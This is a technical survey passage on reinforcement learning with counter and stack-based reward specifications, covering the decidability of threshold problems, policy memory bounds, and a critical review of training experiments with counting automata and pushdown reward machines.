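Thresholds lead to a famous problem in number theory. Suppose the agent visits A $n$ times and must then let a random process run for exactly $n$ steps. It succeeds if the process ends in a target state. Let the process have three states arranged in a circle, and let it move on with probability 0.9 and stay put with probability 0.1. If the target is two moves ahead, the success probabilities $p_n$ are:

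| $n$ | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| $p_n$ | 0 | 0.81 | 0.243 | 0.049 | 0.599 |

The best choice is $n = 2$, and for larger $n$ the values oscillate around $1/3$ by smaller and smaller amounts. A program can test the threshold 0.8 by checking a few values of $n$. But if a process has many states and the threshold equals the limit of the $p_n$, it may be very hard to tell whether any $p_n$ exceeds it.

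For a threshold $\lambda$, the numbers $u_n = \lambda - p_n$ satisfy a linear recurrence, meaning each term is a fixed weighted sum of the previous $k$ terms. The agent can beat the threshold if and only if some $u_n$ is negative. Deciding whether all terms of a linear recurrence are non-negative is called the Positivity problem, and nobody has found a general algorithm for it despite decades of work. Piribauer and Baier note that even an algorithm for recurrences with $k = 6$ would be a major breakthrough in number theory.

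Piribauer and Baier prove that any algorithm for the threshold problem in one-counter decision processes would also solve the Positivity problem, even if every end state counts as success. This does not show that the threshold problem is undecidable, and Ajdarów, Main and colleagues (2025), in *Taming Infinity one Chunk at a Time*, still list the version with chosen end states as not known to be decidable. They make it decidable by restricting the policies. A policy must divide the counter values into intervals and treat all values in an interval alike, and the designer limits the number and length of the intervals. A program can then decide whether such a policy beats the threshold, using a polynomial amount of memory.

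Approximation is easier than exact comparison. If every end state counts, Brázdil and colleagues' 2011 algorithm computes $v^*$ to within any chosen error in exponential time. When the counter is very high, the best probability of success is close to the best probability of driving the counter down without limit, and the latter is easy to compute. The algorithm can therefore cut the counter off at a height calculated from the allowed error.

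### Why a stack makes thresholds undecidable

The threshold question is undecidable with a stack. Etessami and Yannakakis prove this in *Recursive Markov Decision Processes and Recursive Stochastic Games* for recursive Markov decision processes whose components may have several exits. Their proof starts from probabilistic automata, and the same idea works directly for a pushdown reward machine in a finite environment.

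A probabilistic finite automaton reads a word letter by letter. On the letter $\sigma$ it moves from state $i$ to state $j$ with probability $M_\sigma[i,j]$, and $P(w)$ is the probability that it is in an accepting state after reading $w$. No program can decide whether $P(w) > \lambda$ for some word $w$. *Probabilistic Finite Automaton Emptiness is undecidable* (2024) lists three different proofs of this, the earliest by Nasu and Honda in 1969.

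Rote's version of the proof uses the Post correspondence problem. Each letter of the automaton stands for one of the word pairs, so reading a sequence of letters builds up two strings $v$ and $w$. The strings consist of the blocks 11 and 12, and one can read them as decimal fractions $0.v$ and $0.w$. Rote chooses matrices whose product yields the number

$$\frac{10^{-2|v|}}{99} - (0.v - 0.w)^2,$$

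where $|v|$ is the length of $v$. This number is positive if $v = w$ and negative otherwise. For $v = 11$ and $w = 12$, for instance, the first term is about 0.000001 and the second is 0.0001. Rote then rescales the matrices so that their entries are probabilities, and the sign of the number becomes a comparison with a threshold of $1/7$. The problem stays undecidable for one fixed automaton with seven states, where only the probabilities of the starting states vary.

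To turn this into a task, let the agent write a word and then repeat it in reverse while the environment plays the automaton:

1. In the writing phase, the agent chooses letters one at a time. Each choice produces that letter as an event, and the machine pushes it onto the stack.
2. The agent ends this phase with an action that produces the event #. The environment draws a starting state for the automaton.
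3. The agent chooses letters again. On each letter $\sigma$ the environment moves from $i$ to $j$ with probability $M_\sigma[i,j]$. The machine pops $\sigma$ if it is on top of the stack and otherwise declares failure.
4. The agent stops. This produces the event y if the automaton is in an accepting state and n if it is not. The machine pays 1 for y if only $Z$ is left on the stack.

The task language is $\{w\,\#\,w^R\,y : w \in \Sigma^*\}$, where $\Sigma$ here is the automaton's alphabet. Its strings are marked palindromes followed by $y$, so a deterministic machine with one stack recognises the language.

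The best probability is $v^* = \sup_w P(w)$, for the following reasons:

- After #, the agent can see how the automaton moves but cannot make use of it. Any letter other than the one on top of the stack leads to failure, and so does stopping early. An agent that wrote $w$ therefore succeeds with probability at most $P(w^R)$, and it achieves this by following the stack.
- A policy may choose its word at random. If it writes $w$ with probability $\rho(w)$, it succeeds with probability at most $\sum_w \rho(w)P(w^R)$. This is an average, so it cannot exceed the supremum. If the agent never ends the writing phase, it never succeeds.
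- Every word is the reverse of some word, so the agent can make the automaton read any word it likes.

So $v^* > \lambda$ if and only if $P(w) > \lambda$ for some word $w$, and no program can decide whether such a word exists. With Rote's seven-state automaton, the environment needs only nine states, including one extra state for writing and one for the end of the episode.

The stack matters because it commits the agent to a word in advance. Suppose the only letter makes the automaton flip a coin, and the automaton accepts if the latest flip was heads. An agent that has to fix the number of flips beforehand succeeds with probability ½, but one that could stop at any time would wait for heads and succeed with probability one.

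With a one-letter alphabet, the agent chooses only the length of the word, so a counter can replace the stack and the threshold question becomes the question about linear recurrences. The threshold question is undecidable with two letters, where there are $2^n$ words of length $n$.

In Etessami and Yannakakis's recursive process, the agent writes a letter by making a call. The component needs one exit for each state of the automaton. When the call returns, the process moves at random from one exit to another, as the automaton would move between states on that letter. The calls return in reverse order by themselves, so the agent does not have to repeat the word.

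### Best probabilities that no program can approximate

Etessami and Yannakakis show that no program can always approximate $v^*$ either. They use a stronger result about probabilistic automata, which goes back to Condon and Lipton. For any $\delta$ between 0 and ½, no program can always tell whether an automaton accepts some word with probability above $1-\delta$ or accepts every word with probability below $\delta$, even when one of the two is guaranteed to hold.

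The proof uses words that record the computation of a two-counter machine. The automaton checks at random whether each step changes the counters correctly. If the machine halts, repeating the correct record enough times gives a word that the automaton accepts with high probability. If the machine never halts, every record contains errors, and the automaton almost always rejects.

In the word-repeating task, this means no program can distinguish $v^* > 1-\delta$ from $v^* \leq \delta$. Adding a debt like the one in the delivery example widens the gap by raising the best probability in the first case to exactly 1. The machine starts with one debt token on the stack, and the agent plays the word-repeating task in rounds. The machine pushes each round's letters on top of the tokens and removes them by the end of the round. The event y then removes a token, and n adds one. The task is complete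 when no tokens are left.

If the automaton accepts some word with probability above ½, the agent can clear the debt with probability one by using that word in every round. If instead no word has an acceptance probability above $\delta$, let $r = \delta/(1-\delta)$. When the debt is $d$, the expected value of $r^d$ after the next round is at most its current value, whichever word the agent uses. The value of $r^d$ starts at $r$ and equals 1 once the debt is cleared, so the agent clears the debt with probability at most $r$. With $\delta = \varepsilon/(1+\varepsilon)$, this bound is $\varepsilon$.

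For any $\varepsilon$ between 0 and ½, no program can distinguish tasks that an agent can complete with probability one from tasks with $v^* \leq \varepsilon$. Etessami and Yannakakis prove this using a component that calls itself twice after each failure. A program that approximated $v^*$ with a guaranteed error below ½ could make this distinction for small enough $\varepsilon$, so no program can guarantee a smaller error than always guessing ½. This applies only without discounting, which would make very late successes count for almost nothing.

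Without the debt, the word-repeating task would not show that success with probability exactly one is undecidable. A program can decide whether a probabilistic automaton accepts some word with probability one, since it only has to track which states are possible after each letter. No program can decide whether the acceptance probability gets arbitrarily close to one, as Fijalkow (2014) explains in *What is known about the Value 1 Problem for Probabilistic Automata?* According to *Two Recursively Inseparable Problems for Probabilistic Automata* (2017), the problem is undecidable even if all transition probabilities are 0, ½ or 1.

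### What remains decidable with a stack

A program can still evaluate a given policy if the policy uses only finite memory. The environment, policy and machine then form a random process with a stack and no choices. The program replaces each triple $(q,z,q')$ from the emptiness test with the probability $[q\,z\,q']$ that the process removes $z$ and arrives in $q'$. If the first step from $q$ replaces $z$ with $z_1z_2$ and leads to $q_1$, for instance, it contributes its own probability times

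$$\sum_{q_2} [q_1\,z_1\,q_2]\,[q_2\,z_2\,q'].$$

The resulting equations are quadratic, and the correct probabilities are their smallest non-negative solution. Winkler, Gehnen and Katoen (2021), in *Model Checking Temporal Properties of Recursive Probabilistic Programs*, note that one can't always write these probabilities using roots, but a program can still compare them with a threshold. *Model checking probabilistic systems against pushdown specifications* (2012) proves that this is possible for any finite random process and any deterministic pushdown specification.

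A program can confirm that $v^*$ exceeds a threshold by testing finite-memory policies one after another, but the search never ends if no policy beats the threshold. Finite-memory policies are enough because the best probability of success within $k$ steps approaches $v^*$ as $k$ grows, and a policy for $k$ steps needs only finite memory.

The questions about $v^*$ itself are decidable for recursive processes whose components have only one exit. A call to such a component can return in only one way, so the probability that the call returns and the caller then finishes is the product of the probabilities of the two steps. Etessami and Yannakakis write one equation for each position in the process, with a product for calls, an average for random moves and a maximum for the agent's choices. The smallest non-negative solution again gives the best probabilities.

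For example, suppose a repair robot has two tools. The first fixes a fault with probability 0.4 and otherwise turns it into two faults. The second fixes it with probability 0.7 and otherwise ruins the machine. The best probability of clearing one fault satisfies

$$x = \max(0.4 + 0.6x^2,\ 0.7).$$

The smallest solution is 0.7, since the first tool would then give only $0.4 + 0.6 \times 0.49 = 0.694$, so the robot should use the second tool every time. Optimal policies always exist for one-exit processes. A program can decide whether $v^* = 1$ in polynomial time and test thresholds with polynomial memory.

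Few of the stack tasks above fit this restriction. A recursive version of the treasure task needs several exits to pass on the agent's cell, as in the battery task. Adding a regular requirement to a one-exit process has a similar effect, because the reward machine's state carries over when a call returns. Etessami and Yannakakis prove that even one fixed regular requirement makes success with probability one undecidable again.

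The table lists the results for each class. "PSPACE" means that a polynomial amount of memory is enough.

| Class of tasks | $v^* > 0$ | Success with probability exactly one | Success arbitrarily close to one | $v^*$ above a threshold |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Regular, given as a machine | Polynomial time | Polynomial time | Same as exactly one | Polynomial time |
| One counter, chosen end states | Polynomial time | Exponential time; PSPACE-hard | Open as of 2024 | Open as of 2025; an algorithm would solve the Positivity problem |
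| One-exit recursive processes | Polynomial time | Polynomial time | Same as exactly one | PSPACE |
| Deterministic context-free | Polynomial time | Undecidable | Undecidable | Undecidable |
| Two or more counters | Undecidable | Undecidable | Undecidable | Undecidable |
| Context-sensitive | Undecidable | Undecidable | Undecidable | Undecidable |
| Recursively enumerable | Undecidable | Undecidable | Undecidable | Undecidable |

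## How much memory an optimal policy needs

The achievability results assume the agent has unlimited time. In training, an episode is usually limited to $n$ steps, so only finitely many traces, of at most $n$ events each, can occur. Since every finite language is regular, a finite reward machine can then express any task. The classes still differ in how large this machine must be and in how many situations a policy may have to distinguish.

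### Tasks under an episode limit

Glaister and Shallit study this size for arbitrary languages in *Automaticity III*. They write $A_L(n)$ for the number of states in the smallest deterministic finite automaton that agrees with $L$ on all strings of length at most $n$, though it may be wrong about longer ones. This number equals the size of the largest set of traces in which any two have a continuation that succeeds after exactly one of them and keeps both within $n$ events. History equivalence uses the same test without the length limit.

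| Task | $A_L(10)$ | $A_L(20)$ | Growth with $n$ |
|---|---|---|---|
| A then B | 4 | 4 | None |
| Matching visits | 11 | 21 | Linear |
| Three equal counts | 12 | 30 | Quadratic |
| Treasure and back | 684 | 699,052 | Exponential |

In the treasure task, a successful trace with $m$ outward moves has $2m+2$ events, so an agent limited to ten events can make at most four outward moves. There are $1 + 4 + 16 + 64 + 256 = 341$ outward paths of up to four moves, and each needs its own state because each requires a different return route. The return trip needs another 341 states, one for each possible remaining route. Success and failure add two more, for a total of 684 states. The state counts for the counting tasks follow from the formulas for capped counts, since ten events allow $N \leq 4$ in matching visits and $N \leq 3$ in the three-counts task.

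The table's order differs from that of the Chomsky hierarchy. A machine with a single stack cannot check for three equal counts, but that task takes far less memory than the context-free treasure task. If a task has only one kind of event, about $n$ states are always enough, even if the task is undecidable. A finite machine also exists for the halting-program task at every $n$, but no program can construct it for every $n$, because such a program would solve the halting problem.

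If a task is not regular, $A_L(n)$ is at least $(n+3)/2$ for infinitely many $n$, by a theorem of Karp that Glaister and Shallit cite. For any language over two symbols, $A_L(n)$ is at most on the order of $2^n/n$, and some context-free languages come close to this bound. In Glaister and Shallit's example, a trace is a string of zeros and ones followed by a short code for a position in the string. The trace succeeds if the symbol at that position is 1. Since the code can specify any position, the automaton has to store almost everything it reads. For every $\varepsilon > 0$, a version of this language needs on the order of $2^{n(1-\varepsilon)}$ states.

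### The whole stack or only its top

A pushdown reward machine works for every $n$, so it keeps tracking paths that are already too long. In the treasure task it pushes every outward move, so many more stack contents can arise than a machine built for ten events would need.

Varricchione and colleagues bound the number of stacks in an episode of $n$ events. Suppose that a transition adds at most $m$ symbols and that at most $e$ silent transitions push symbols between two events. Each event then adds at most $m(e+1)$ symbols, so the stack is never higher than $h = nm(e+1)$. With $|\Gamma| \geq 2$ stack symbols, the number of possible stacks is

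$$1 + |\Gamma| + |\Gamma|^2 + \dots + |\Gamma|^h = \frac{|\Gamma|^{h+1}-1}{|\Gamma|-1}.$$

With a single stack symbol, there are only $h+1$ possible stacks. This is their Theorem 1, which applies to full policies, which see the whole stack.

In the treasue task, the machine pushes one of four directions per move and never pushes silently, so $h = n$. The symbol $Z$ always stays at the bottom, so it doesn't affect the number of stacks. That number could reach 1,398,101 for $n = 10$ and about 1.5 trillion for $n = 20$, but the walls of the nine-cell grid rule out most of these stacks. The number of possible paths grows eightfold every two moves instead of sixteenfold, which leaves 51,492 stacks for $n = 10$ and 1.7 billion for $n = 20$.

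A top-$k$ policy sees the environment state, the machine state and only the top $k$ stack symbols. By Theorem 2, the number of possible stack strings it can see is given by the same formula with $k$ in place of $h$. With four directions, there are 5 such strings for $k = 1$ and 21 for $k = 2$, however long the episode is. In the grid, with nine cells and two working states, a top-1 policy is a table with $9 \times 2 \times 5 = 90$ rows. A table with a row for every cell, working state and full stack would have about 25 million rows for $n = 10$.

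Theorems 3 and 4 concern counters. A counter can store a stack as a number, so every deterministic context-free task has a counting reward automaton whose policy grows no faster than the bound for full stacks (Theorem 3). This holds if one counts only the counter values that occur. In the base-5 code for paths, up to ten moves can produce 1,398,101 different numbers, but the largest is 9,765,624, so a table with a row for every number up to the maximum would be about seven times as large as necessary.

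Theorem 4 considers the palindromes of zeros and ones with a marked midpoint, a task on which every counting automaton needs exponentially many configurations. As before, each of the $2^n$ possible first halves of length $n$ needs its own configuration, about a million for $n = 20$. The argument is not specific to counters, since a stack machine also needs a separate configuration for each first half, so a full policy for it grows exponentially too.

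These are worst-case bounds. Varricchione and colleagues note that for strings of zeros followed by equally many ones, the number of configurations grows only linearly with $n$, with either a stack or a counter. The formula in Theorem 1 can overestimate the number of stacks. For example, their translation of a one-counter automaton uses two stack symbols, # and □, for which the formula allows more than $2^n$ stacks. If the machine pushes one □ per event, only $n+1$ stacks can arise, because # always stays at the bottom.

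### Scoring a history and acting on it

A machine that scores histories must distinguish two histories if adding the same continuation to both could give different scores. An agent needs to distinguish them only if they call for different actions. In the matching visits task, the machine must store the number of visits to A, but the agent doesn't need to. It can visit A until B opens, go to B, and then enter C repeatedly until the reward arrives. The only extra memory this policy uses is one bit, which records whether the agent has visited B.

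The treasure task is similar. On the way out, the agent's cell determines the shortest route to the treasure, and on the way back the top symbol determines the only correct move. A top-1 policy can therefore be optimal, although the machine needs the whole path to evaluate it.

The amount of memory an agent needs also depends on the environment. For "A then B" in the grid, an agent without memory can succeed by taking the detour through the middle row. If the environment were only the top row, the agent would have to pass through the start cell twice and leave it in a different direction each time, so it would need memory.

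In *How to Play Optimally for Regular Objectives?*, Bouyer, Fijalkow and colleagues (2022) look for memory that suffices in every environment. They study games on a graph where an opponent makes some of the moves and the agent must win for certain. The automaton for the task always provides enough memory, but a smaller structure may suffice. Given the automaton, a program can check in polynomial time whether a proposed memory structure suffices. Deciding whether some structure with a given number of states suffices is NP-complete, so probably no fast algorithm exists. In both problems, the memory may depend only on the events. Memory that follows the agent's exact route can sometimes be smaller, but a designer has to build it again for each environment.

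Chance can increase the memory an agent needs. A machine for the task "visit A ten times" needs eleven states. If moves never fail and only success matters, the agent can ignore the count and keep visiting A. But if the agent can choose between a safe route, which gives one visit and ends the episode, and a risky one, which gives a visit and returns the agent with probability ½ and otherwise ends the episode without a visit, it should take the safe route only when it needs exactly one more visit. It therefore has to keep count.

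Varricchione and colleagues built an environment called PaintWorld in which the agent has to see the entire stack. Each episode starts with one to five paint stains, and the machine pushes one symbol for each. The agent orders one to five units of soap at a time and incurs a penalty of $i/(i+1)$ for ordering $i$ units, so one large order is penalized less than several small ones. For three stains, a single order of three units incurs a penalty of 0.75, while three orders of one unit incur 1.5 in total. The best choice is to order exactly as many units as there are stains.

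A top-$k$ policy cannot tell $k$ stains from more than $k$. If each unit removes one stain, any excess is wasted and all five numbers of stains are equally likely, the best policies have these average penalties:

| Symbols visible | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Average penalty | 0.833 | 0.767 | 0.733 | 0.717 | 0.710 |

An agent that sees one symbol should always order five units. Varricchione and colleagues trained one agent for each number $k$ of visible stack symbols from 1 to 5, for 500 episodes each, and tested it on every number of stains. The agents did better the more symbols they saw, and only the one that saw the full stack reached the optimum. PaintWorld shows that hiding the stack can reduce reward, but the task is regular because there are never more than five stains.

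### Testing whether the top is enough

Varricchione and colleagues propose a test for whether a designer can safely hide the rest of the stack. They call two states of the product process $k$-stack equivalent if they agree in the environment state, the machine state and the top $k$ symbols. The test first computes the optimal value of every product state by value iteration, which repeatedly applies

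$$v(x) \leftarrow \max_a \mathbb{E}\big[r + \gamma\, v(x')\big],$$

where $x'$ is the product state that follows $x$. According to their Proposition 1, if all equivalent states then have the same value and the same set of optimal actions, the best top-$k$ policy is as good as the best full policy. The proof is short. Under this condition, some optimal full policy chooses its actions by the top $k$ symbols alone, and a top-$k$ policy can copy it.

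Value iteration converges even with infinitely many possible stacks if $\gamma < 1$, because the rewards are bounded and each round multiplies the largest error by at most $\gamma$. But no program can update infinitely many values or compare them all. Varricchione and colleagues therefore suggest limiting the stack's height, for instance to the length of an episode, which makes the product finite.

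The test still takes a lot of computation, because it solves the full problem to check whether a smaller one would have been enough. For the treasure task with $n = 20$, it would have to go through billions of stacks even in the small grid. The limit can also affect the result, because an agent with a full stack cannot push another move. Its best action may therefore differ from its best action with a shorter stack that has the same top.

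The condition is also stricter than necessary, and with discounting it fails for the treasure task. Suppose the agent has just taken the treasure in C. If it came by ddr, the reward arrives on the fourth step and is worth $0.9^3 = 0.729$ at $\gamma = 0.9$. If it came by duddr, it has to retrace a detour, and the reward is worth $0.9^5 = 0.590$. Both states have an r on top of the stack and require a move left, but their values differ, so a top-1 policy would fail the test. For $\gamma < 1$, it is enough that all equivalent states share at least one optimal action, because a policy that always takes a shared action is optimal from every state, even if equivalent states have different values.

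### When the agent can ignore the stack altogether

For some classes of problems, a theorem makes the test unnecessary. Etessami and Yannakakis prove that in a recursive process where each component has one exit, an agent whose goal is to end the run has an optimal policy that ignores the history and the stack. This policy assigns one fixed action to each position, so its table is finite even though the stack can grow without limit.

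This is again because a call can return in only one way. Nothing the agent does inside the current call affects its chances once the call returns, so it should maximise the probability of returning, whatever is on the stack.

This does not yet show that a fixed choice achieves the maximum, because an agent could keep choosing a promising position without ever finishing. Etessami and Yannakakis rule this out by improving a policy one choice at a time:

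- Suppose that the current policy moves from position $u$ to $v$ and succeeds from there with probability $t_1$, but would succeed from another available position $w$ with a higher probability $t_2$.
- Treat the probability of success from $u$ as an unknown $t$. The probability of success from $w$ is then a function $f(t)$, a power series with non-negative coefficients. It is therefore increasing and convex, and $f(1) \leq 1$.
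- If the policy switches from $v$ to $w$, the new probability of success from $u$ is the smallest solution of $f(t) = t$. Since $f(t_1) = t_2 > t_1$, convexity implies that $f(t) > t$ for all $t \leq t_1$. Between $t_1$ and $t_2$, $f(t)$ is at least $t_2$ and so still above $t$. The smallest solution is therefore at least $t_2$, and the switch is an improvement.

There are only finitely many policies of this kind, so the improvements eventually stop. The final policy satisfies the equations for the best probabilities of success, which makes it optimal.

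With two exits the theorem fails. Etessami and Yannakakis give an example in which an agent that goes $n$ calls deep succeeds with probability $1 - 2^{-n}$, as in the task of collecting coin flips. A deterministic policy that ignores the stack either makes calls forever or makes none, so its probability of success is 0. In this example, a randomized policy can do well without using the stack. If it makes another call with probability $p$ each time, it succeeds with probability $p/(2-p)$, which is about 0.98 for $p = 0.99$. The theorem also fails for one-exit processes if the goal is to reach a particular position at any stack depth instead of finishing the run.

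### When the agent can ignore the counter

Brázdil and colleagues prove a similar result for a single counter. If the agent only has to bring the counter to zero, and any end state counts as success, then one deterministic policy that ignores the counter succeeds with probability one from every configuration where any policy can. An algorithm can find this policy in polynomial time.

The counter can matter when success is uncertain. Suppose an agent must deliver either one parcel or five, with equal probability. It can deliver them by hand, one at a time, where each delivery succeeds with probability 0.9 and otherwise the agent breaks down permanently. Or it can order a van, which takes all remaining parcels with probability 0.8 and otherwise never comes. Delivering by hand is better for one parcel (0.9 against 0.8), but the van is better for five (0.8 against $0.9^5 = 0.59$). An agent that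 sees the counter succeeds with probability 0.85, compared with 0.8 for one that always uses the van and 0.745 for one that never does.

The counter can also matter when only certain end states count as success. There may then be no optimal policy, as in the coin-flip task. But Brázdil and colleagues construct a policy that succeeds with probability one from every configuration where this is possible. The policy needs the counter's exact value only up to some bound, and above that only the remainder after division by a fixed number, because the pattern of configurations where such success is possible eventually repeats.

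The remainder can be information that no top-$k$ policy has. Suppose that the agent collects one token per visit to A until B opens, then must choose one of two doors. Behind either door, the tokens disappear one by one, and a lamp switches between green and red each time one disappears. The lamp starts green behind the left door and red behind the right one, and the agent succeeds if it is green at the end. The agent should therefore go left if the number of tokens is even and right if it is odd.

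This choice depends only on whether the number of tokens is even, so one bit of memory is enough. If the machine stores the tokens as identical squares on a stack, however, a top-$k$ policy can determine the number only when it is below $k$. When the number is $k$ or more, the policy has to guess and is right at most two times out of three, so it fails with probability at least $2^{-(k-1)}/3$, or about 2 per cent for $k = 5$. Increasing $k$ reduces the error but never removes it. A better solution is to record in the machine's state whether the number is even, so that the agent can ignore the stack.

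### Machine states and configurations

Two published claims about counters appear to conflict. Bester and colleagues write that the greater expressive power of counters "does not come at the cost of increased automaton complexity", while Varricchione and colleagues write that it "can come at a significant computational cost".

Bester and colleagues count the machine states that a designer must write down, while Varricchione and colleagues count the configurations that a policy may have to distinguish. The office errand shows how much these numbers can differ. In the table, success and failure count as one configuration each.

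| Maximum amount of mail | 3 | 10 | 100 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Working states of the counting automaton | 3 | 3 | 3 |
| Configurations it can reach | 14 | 77 | 5,252 |
| States of the smallest finite automaton | 12 | 68 | 5,153 |

The counting automaton is much easier to write and check, and it needs no maximum. But an agent that sees the exact counter values has slightly more situations to learn about than one with a reward machine, because the automaton distinguishes "all coffees made" from "partly delivered" even when the same number of deliveries remains and the rest of the task is identical.

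A table is even larger if it includes configurations that cannot occur. The product process that Bester and colleagues define includes every combination of counter values up to a maximum. For ten items of mail, this gives $3 \times 11 \times 11 = 363$ working configurations, of which only 75 can occur.

Varricchione and colleagues therefore describe a real drawback, but most of it comes from the task rather than the counters. The exponential growth in Theorem 4 occurs on a task that a counting automaton without silent transitions cannot express.

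Their comparison also favours the stack, because it sets policies that see only the top of the stack against policies that see the exact value of every counter. A designer can hide counter values too. In the office errand, if the agent can see whether any mail is left to collect, it only needs to know the machine's state and whether the first counter is zero, so that it can stop making coffee at the right time. For matching visits, Varricchione and colleagues in effect trained such an agent. The top symbol of their stack shows only whether the count has reached zero, so their top-1 policy is a counter policy that sees the zero test but not the count.

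For the treasure task, a counting automaton could keep the latest move in its state and encode only the earlier moves in a counter. A policy that sees the state but not the counters would then have the same 90 rows as the top-1 policy. The remaining difference would be running time, since the counting automaton would still need exponentially many silent transitions. These transitions probably cut episodes short in the maze experiments.

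## What the training experiments found

Bester and colleagues ran the first training experiments with counters, and Varricchione and colleagues later compared counters with a stack. All the environments are small simulations. The agent always starts with a complete machine for its task, so it only has to learn how to act.

### One counting automaton against many reward machines

In their first experiment, Bester and colleagues trained agents to visit A $N$ times, then B, then C, and then visit D as often as they had visited A. They counted how many environment steps each method needed to learn a policy that solves this task, averaged over 40 trials. An agent with a counting automaton learned a single policy for all values of $N$. The alternatives used the counterfactual method CRM, with or without extra rewards for progress, on a separate reward machine for each $N$. The agent with the counting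 automaton needed far fewer steps.

Much of this advantage probably comes from using separate reward machines, because an agent that starts afresh for each $N$ has to relearn where the letters are.

In the thesis, Bester made a fairer comparison on the matching-visits task. He chose $N$ from 1, 2 and 3 with equal probability in each episode, and trained the agents for 100,000 steps with a reward of 1 for completing the task. CRM with one reward machine and CQL, the version of CRM for counters, learned almost equally fast. Both did much better than ordinary Q-learning, and the difference was larger than the 95 per cent confidence intervals.

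Bester had predicted that CQL and CRM would tie. If a reward machine has one state for every combination of automaton state and counter values, each experience that CQL generates has a counterpart in CRM with the same action and reward. The two methods therefore learn from the same information. In episodes of limited length, counters save the designer work but don't reduce the number of samples the agent needs.

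Measurements in the thesis also explain why ordinary Q-learning falls behind. Bester compared CRM with a deep Q-network (DQN), which replaces Q-learning's table with a neural network and trains it on randomly chosen past steps. As $N$ grew, an agent that moved at random completed the task less often, so the DQN's stored steps contained less reward. With CRM, the stored reward stayed almost constant, because whenever the agent enters C, CRM also adds a hypothetical step in which this was the last required visit, and that step earns the reward.

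### The office errand

On the mail-and-coffee task, Bester and colleagues report that CQL learned significantly faster than CRM in all cases, over five trials. In the thesis, with one to three items of mail and 100,000 steps, CQL and CRM tied again, while ordinary Q-learning rarely completed the task. The proof that the two methods tie also applies to this task, so the earlier gap probably came from how the team built the reward machines or trained the agents.

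The paper also compares CQL with CRM plus automated reward shaping, which adds a reward for each change of machine state. Bester later described a weakness of this method. It gives each machine state $u$ a potential $\Phi(u) = -V(u)$, where $V(u)$ is the best discounted return that the machine alone would allow from $u$. A move from $u$ to $u'$ then earns an additional

$$\gamma\,\Phi(u') - \Phi(u).$$

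In matching visits with $N = 3$ and $\gamma = 0.9$, the starting state has $V = 0.9^6 = 0.53$. The agent gets no extra reward for its first correct visit to A, 0.053 for a step on which nothing happens, and 0.53 for a mistake that ends the episode.

In theory, the extra rewards don't change the best policy, because their discounted total is 0.53 on every run. For example, an agent that does nothing forever collects $0.053/(1-0.9) = 0.53$. But an agent that has not yet found the real reward gets a larger immediate reward for failing than for making progress, so CRM with shaping may be a weak baseline.

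Both the paper and the thesis emphasise that the reward machine grows with the maximum amount of mail, while the counting automaton does not. Bester and colleagues argue that such large machines are hard to specify and check, but they generated theirs from a template with the maximum length as a parameter rather than writing them by hand. In the thesis, Bester counted the independent paths through the programs that build each type of machine, and the programs for reward machines scored much worse. This measure depends on programming style, since a program that loops over the possible counts has the same number of paths for every limit.

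In a third experiment, Bester and colleagues tested whether a language model can write the automaton. They asked ChatGPT to turn the instruction "collect exactly one item of mail and deliver it without breaking a decoration" into a formal language and then into an automaton. ChatGPT's automaton was correct, with three states and a trap state for mistakes. Agents with neural networks then trained on the task for 12,000 steps in each of ten trials, and CQL and CRM performed similarly. Since the task involves no counting, the experiment does not show that a language model can write a counting automaton.

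### Following moving targets

The thesis also includes a task with continuous positions. The agent is a puck that must stay close to three moving targets, one after the other, for $N$ time steps each. It fails if it comes too close to the wrong target or to an enemy that chases it. Twelve numbers describe the positions and velocities, and the agent has five actions. Bester gave the automaton a counter for each target, which holds the number of steps the agent must still stay close to it.

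This task is regular for any fixed $N$, because the counters only count down from a known number and are not needed to compare one stage with another. The experiment therefore tests how well the method works with neural networks, but not whether the agent can learn a task that reward machines can't express.

The agents trained for 500,000 steps, once with a reward only at the end and once with continuous rewards that depended on the distance to the target. In both versions, the methods with invented experiences did much better than a plain DQN. CDQN, a version of CQL for neural networks, was the best non-hierarchical method. With continuous rewards, it did about as well after 100,000 steps as CRM did after 400,000.

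The counters do not explain this difference either. CDQN updated its network four times per environment step and CRM only once, so both had made 400,000 updates at that point. Bester likewise attributes the gain to the extra updates, which are also possible with a reward machine.

Bester also tried a hierarchical method, which learns a separate policy for each change of machine configuration and another policy that chooses among them. On the two grid tasks it learned somewhat faster than CQL, and on the puck task it achieved the best final results. But it can settle on a worse policy than CQL, because each separate policy is trained to finish its own part quickly, regardless of what comes next.

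### A stack on the letter grid

Varricchione and colleagues tested their agents in ten episodes at regular intervals during training. They scaled the rewards to lie between −1 and 1 and plotted the median and the middle half of the results. For their first task, matching visits, they took the environment and the counting automaton from Bester and colleagues' published code.

In the first version of their paper, from August 2025, Varricchione and colleagues trained four agents. Two used a pushdown reward machine with ordinary Q-learning; one of these saw only the top stack symbol, and the other saw the full stack. The remaining two used the counting automaton, one with ordinary Q-learning and one with CQL. The top-symbol agent and the CQL agent learned the task. The other two improved only towards the end of training and did not catch up.

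The version published in November adds two agents that use CpRM, which extends counterfactual updates to stacks. After each step, CpRM computes what would have happened in every machine state with every stack seen so far in training. Both agents learned faster than all the others, including the one that sees the full stack.

The results fit what each agent can see. In an episode with five visits to A, the full-stack agent has a different stack on each trip to C and must learn separately what to do with each one. Such episodes are also rare, about one in 32. An agent that sees only the top symbol treats nearly all of these trips as the same situation, so it can use what it learned from short episodes. Counterfactual updates have a similar effect because a single trip to C updates the estimates for every count.

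The experiment does not show an advantage of stacks over counters. With ordinary Q-learning, the full-stack agent and the counter agent performed similarly, as expected, since both know the exact count. The top-symbol agent probably did better because it sees only the equivalent of a zero test, which an agent with a counter could also be given.

### Treasure mazes

For the treasure task, Varricchione and colleagues used three mazes and ended each episode when it reached a limit on either steps or real time.

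| Agent | 5 × 5 | 10 × 10 | 20 × 20 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Q-learning, top stack symbol | Solved | Solved | Solved |
| Q-learning, full stack | Solved | Not solved | Not solved |
| Q-learning, counters | Solved | Not solved | Not solved |
| CpRM, top symbol or full stack | Accounts differ | Not solved | Not solved |
| CQL, counters | Not solved | Not solved | Not solved |

Varricchione and colleagues write in the plot's caption that the CpRM agents solved the smallest maze, but in the main text that these agents could not learn the task because episodes ended too early.

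The time limit makes the comparison with counters hard to interpret. To record move number $i$ (counting from 0) in its base-4 code for the path, the counting automaton must add the move's digit times $4^i$, in steps of 4. For a move to the right, whose digit is 3, this takes 786,432 additions at $i = 10$ and about 805 million at $i = 15$. Varricchione and colleagues believe these additions used up the time and ended the episodes early.

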